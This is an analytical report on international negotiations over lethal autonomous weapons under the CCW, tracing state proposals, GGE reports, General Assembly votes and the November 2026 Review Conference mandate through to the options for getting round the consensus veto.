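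Article 1 prohibits designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or spread terror among them, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. No army would openly say it wanted a weapon for these purposes. Because of the word "invariably", a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would fall outside that second prohibition. Article 4 would still require a commander who expected such harm to call off the attack. The articles do not ban weapons that target people.

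A second paragraph of Article 1 comes closer to Austria's idea by allowing states to develop these weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as distinction and proportionality require. But Austria would oblige commanders to limit time and area, while the six states ask developers to consider such limits as possible precautions. Precautions also "may include" monitoring the weapon in use. Under Article 2, whether a soldier may lawfully rely on the weapon's autonomy can depend on how well it is likely to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Article 5 adds that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon because it could spare civilians.

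Under Article 7, the articles create no legal obligation. According to Acheson, Canada described such guidelines as compatible with a binding instrument, which states could pursue once they had agreed on definitions. Moyes and Sohrabi objected that, beyond restating existing law, the text did little to clarify which weapons it would prohibit. This criticism is fair for Article 1, but the rest of the text is more useful. The six states list six kinds of information for a commander to weigh when judging proportionality, and they call for understandable controls, training, and the reporting and investigation of incidents. An army could turn these provisions into instructions more easily than anything in Austria's paper.

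### Draft Protocol VI

A mainly Latin American group instead proposed a legally binding sixth protocol to the CCW. Eleven states submitted the first version in August 2022: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined them for the 2023 version, WP.6. Twelve of these 14 had signed the 23-state paper with Austria, but Austria did not sign the draft protocol.

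The 2022 version, Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), would ban developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using an autonomous weapon if its designers meant it to attack outside meaningful human control *and* its use does not comply with IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. The "and" weakens the ban considerably, and the drafters may have meant "or". As written, a weapon outside human control would not be banned as long as its use complied with both IHL principles and the dictates of public conscience, and a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers would not be banned as long as an operator kept control.

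A separate duty would cover some of the weapons that the ban misses. Each party would have to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life, and the draft's definition of such control includes being able to deactivate the weapon or abort its operation. A weapon outside human control would therefore breach the protocol even if the ban did not cover it. On a strict reading, the anti-tank munitions that Austria's more flexible third condition could allow would also breach the protocol.

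The protocol also covers matters that Austria did not address. Parties would have to avoid datasets that perpetuate gender or racial bias, prevent lasting environmental damage, keep a register of their autonomous weapons, report on compliance every year and meet annually. These provisions would make it easier to check whether states complied, but they would also give military powers more to object to, and a new protocol needs consensus. Like the draft articles, the 2022 version contains no ban on targeting people.

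### What the GGE adopted in May 2023

In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, SIPRI's account of 2023, Boulanin writes that most states clearly supported two tiers by that spring. Damico, still the chair, used the written proposals to prepare an ambitious draft for the May session, the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). The draft included much of what Austria wanted. States were not to use weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and control, systems had to be "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable", and users had to be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable them.

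Austria, Cuba, Denmark, Germany, Pakistan, Sweden and others criticised the draft for not linking the prohibition to ethics or human control. Austria, Ecuador and Cuba also wanted to prohibit weapons that were not predictable, understandable and traceable. The United States answered that these terms do not appear in IHL, and Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence. Boulanin noted that the American and British armed forces had already adopted similar principles at home, yet both governments resisted them in Geneva. Their position is less inconsistent than it looks, because a state can change its own policy at will but needs other states' consent to change an agreed rule. Still, Austria and Mexico had the stronger legal argument. They replied that the purpose of the CCW is to develop IHL further, so a requirement should not be refused just because existing law lacks it.

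On the last day, at Russia's insistence, the meeting excluded observer states, international organisations and campaigners, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The talks ended in the early hours of 20 May. In the adopted text, published in French as the GGE's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), states agreed on three main points:

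- They must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law".
- They need control over these weapons in order to comply with the law.
- When necessary, they should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, and train operators.

The first point nearly repeats a conclusion from 2019. The ICRC said that it added nothing to existing law, since it gave no guidance on which weapons were incapable of lawful use and, by covering only use, left states free to develop them. The limits in the third point were new in an agreed report, and they match part of Austria's third condition. But Damico's draft had copied them almost word for word from the American-led articles, which probably helps explain why they survived. The limits apply only "when necessary", which each state decides for itself, and Acheson (2023),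 in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, pointed out that this phrase turned them into suggestions.

The group did not adopt most of Austria's other proposals. It dropped the requirements that users understand a weapon and be able to trace its effects, which were the substance of the first condition. It also dropped the power to interrupt a weapon, after the United States and Britain argued that this was a higher standard than the law sets for other weapons. It kept the word "control" only by removing "human" before it, which Austria regretted. The report includes a general statement that ethical considerations should guide the group's work, but no dignity clause. States must ensure compliance over a weapon's whole life, but the report does not mention machine learning or a duty to review a weapon again when its software changes.

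Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines had also wanted a mandate to start negotiating a binding instrument. The United States thought the existing mandate was flexible enough, and the group left the decision to the parties' meeting in November.

### Austria's 2024 paper

Austria submitted another paper alone in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.4, titled only "Working paper", which does not show whether Austria changed the three conditions or the dignity clause. In a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General that year, Austria wrote that this could be the present generation's "Oppenheimer Moment" and that international efforts had not kept pace with the technology.

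Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the American-led group, bringing it to ten states, and the group resubmitted its draft articles. Some of Austria's partners from 2021 were working in other groups. Luxembourg submitted a paper with France, Germany and four other European states, and Ireland and Mexico submitted a paper on bias in autonomous weapons with Canada, Costa Rica, Germany and Panama.

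## From the expert group to the Review Conference of November 2026

### Majority votes in New York

Any single party could block Austria's proposals in Geneva, so Austria also worked through the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations and cannot make a state give up a weapon. All 193 UN members can vote on them, including the roughly one third that have not joined the CCW.

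In October 2022 Austria read out a joint statement on behalf of 70 states, which needed no vote. A year later it introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and a new one followed each year. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
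| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completion of the GGE's draft elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The number of states in favour hardly changed, although their requests became more ambitious. In 2026 states called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. An instrument need not be a treaty, so some of the 163 states may not have been asking for one. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the last two. The other opponents in 2026 were Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

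Austria also hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, which more than 140 states attended. As host, it could invite states, experts and campaigners without the consent of the CCW's parties. It issued a chair's summary on its own responsibility, calling for urgent work on a legal instrument. The New York consultations followed in May 2025, and the GGE's chair briefed participants on the work in Geneva, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands records in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States negotiated no rules at either meeting, and even the 2026 resolution left that task to the CCW.

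### The rolling text and its supporters

In November 2023 the CCW's parties had told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the 2026 Review Conference. Both sides could accept this because the elements might end up in either a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's new chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked with a rolling text, a draft that he revised after each round of comments.

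The version of 18 December 2025 records wording on which the expert group had "provisionally found consensus", on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was. It keeps the 23 states' limits on targets, duration and area, and Austria's limit on the number of engagements.

The first tier had fared worse. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that language on "predictability, traceability, and reliability" had been dropped, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that do not allow meaningful human control. The 23 states' proposed ban had centered on predictability, and Austria's first condition had included tracing the outcome back to people.

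Many states were nevertheless ready to negotiate from this draft. In September 2025, 42 states, including Austria, called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" in a joint statement read out by Brazil. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement as a working paper that November, by then on behalf of 44 states. They argued that negotiators could settle any remaining differences.

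Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 supporters at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, partly through a statement by the African Group, and four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. However, some supporters had not said they wanted a binding instrument, and all had endorsed drafts that predated the final session's changes to the text.

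In den Bosch, the chair, said in March that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically be missed and that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on (Al-Monitor, 2026). Belgium warned the March session against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will.

### What the GGE adopted in September 2026

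Before the final session, the ICRC welcomed the draft report in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), judging that it captured much of the substance of the discussions. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), American and Russian delegates pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions before the group adopted the report on 4 September. One person familiar with the talks described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

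Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the ICRC also found little substance in the result. It told the Review Conference that the GGE had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. It said a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the conference, reports these criticisms and summarises the GGE's report.

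The report covers weapons that can kill and that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The anti-tank munitions from the 2018 session would still be covered, because the crew chooses an area rather than a specific vehicle.

According to the report, states are to operate these weapons under responsible human command and control, set appropriate limits on the types of target, duration, area and scale, and make it possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon where feasible. States are also to guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The report contains most of the second tier in weaker form. "Where feasible" is closer to the European paper's exception for weapons that nobody can switch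 off than to Austria's third condition.

### Three proposals for the next mandate

The GGE's mandate was ending, so the Review Conference had to decide whether the group would continue and what it would do. The conference had three main proposals to consider.

| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
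| Elmer Schialer, Peruvian ambassador and designated committee chair | A new protocol | Draft by 2028 | 15 in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |

The seven states circulated their proposal in October and submitted it jointly as CCW/CONF.VII/WP.7, dated 13 November. Five of them had also written the 2021 contributions together, and Belgium and Panama had since replaced Chile and Luxembourg in the group. The seven asked negotiators to build on the GGE's elements and to deal with the open questions during the negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. They listed no prohibitions or restrictions of their own. Relying on the GGE's elements made the proposal easier to support, but negotiations would start from a text that had already lost most of the first tier.

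Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline during the conference, while a clear majority supported Schialer's slower timetable.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, as described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia also objected to the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they continued in closed, informal meetings without observers such as the European Union.

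Løvold followed the wording of the mandate through the last two days:

- By Thursday evening, the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that was.
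- During the night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
- At around 2:00 on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

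Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, because the full name of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". It was also more damaging to the two-tier approach, since those words stated what the instrument would contain. "Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Unlike the expert group, however, that committee knew it was writing a convention.

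Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold blames the United States and Russia together. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates were trying to reach consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the Americans wanted an agreement that did not commit them to binding rules.

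Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

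### The adopted mandate

The GGE's task is now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

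The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group's report is due at their 2028 meeting. The parties adopted Schialer's deadline and the number of days the United States had proposed. They also formally endorsed the elements from September.

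The group now has to write the instrument itself, which goes a little further than its 2023 mandate to formulate elements. But any party can block the adoption of the group's report, and can later block the recommendation on legal form when the parties consider it.

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, described the outcome in terms close to the two-tier approach. He said the coming work would clarify which weapons IHL requires states to ban and which they may keep under regulation, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The mandate allows this but does not require it, because the parties had removed the words that would have required it.

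### Rules with or without the military powers

In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

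The point about speed has some merit. The CCW's last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in 2003 and entered into force three years later. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in 2028 would become binding in 2031, two years after the first version of the American document. Under the seven states' timetable, the gap would be about a year. But voluntary guidelines place no legal duty on governments, however early they receive them.

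Russia said less publicly about its reasons. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold notes that Russia and the United States had earlier said they preferred open-ended "discussions" and voluntary "guidelines", and Russia had argued since 2021 that existing law was sufficient. The conference's final document does not record which states objected or why.

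Some governments that share the humanitarian aim still want the large military powers included. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it needed "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 describes the concern that a protocol without Russia, North Korea and China would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours. Russia and North Korea had just voted against the General Assembly resolution, and China had abstained. Recent withdrawals from the treaty against anti-personnel mines support this view, since several European states left because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it.

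Supporters of a treaty reply that the veto gives these powers no reason to agree. A state that wants no new rules can get its way by refusing, and it faces few consequences. Russia could have let other states negotiate a protocol and declined to join it. Instead, it blocked the talks, which prevented those states from using the CCW to bind themselves.

Such a state would compromise only if refusing led to an outcome it liked even less, such as a treaty written without it. In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed. Russia did not change its position in November, and the warning was probably less credible because the treaty's supporters conceded first. The case for waiting is also weaker than in 2018, because these weapons are no longer hypothetical. Brazil's delegate told the conference that they were "already in use and being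 further developed".

The reply does not show that a treaty without the military powers would work. Such a treaty could still influence them, as the cluster munitions treaty arguably influenced the United States, and it would give its members common rules for their own forces and exports. It would do little for a country that mainly fears an attack by a state outside the treaty. Even so, the Guardian listed Ukraine, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported or were willing to consider a new protocol.

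### Ways round the veto

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states wanting legal rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. One option is the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. There is no finished text on autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would first have to set up negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Austria helped lead that effort, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

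The 163 votes of October 2026 do not guarantee a majority for this. Those states voted for negotiations in the CCW, and some of them, such as Japan, wanted the issue to stay there. Until at least 2028, opponents can also use the new mandate to argue that a second process would duplicate the first.

A treaty negotiated outside the UN would not need a vote. A willing government could host the talks, invite whoever wanted to come and let the participants set their own rules, as happened with mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty campaigns, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Fifteen months from November 2026 is February 2028, before the GGE's report is due. The hosts could also restore the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. But some of the 76 states that endorsed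 the rolling text might stay away, since not all of them have asked for binding rules.

A majority of the CCW's parties can have a conference convened under Article 8, which would keep the negotiations inside the convention. Before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to consider a procedural option if they could not agree on a mandate. Seventy parties had supported negotiations on the GGE's text, and 65 are needed to call the conference, so six defections would be enough to prevent it. It is also easier for a state to support negotiations than to force them on Russia and the United States.

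Even if the conference met, one party could block the protocol unless the majority first established that it could decide by vote. Opponents would say that this change also needs consensus. In November 2026 the parties could not even agree to adopt their usual rules of procedure.
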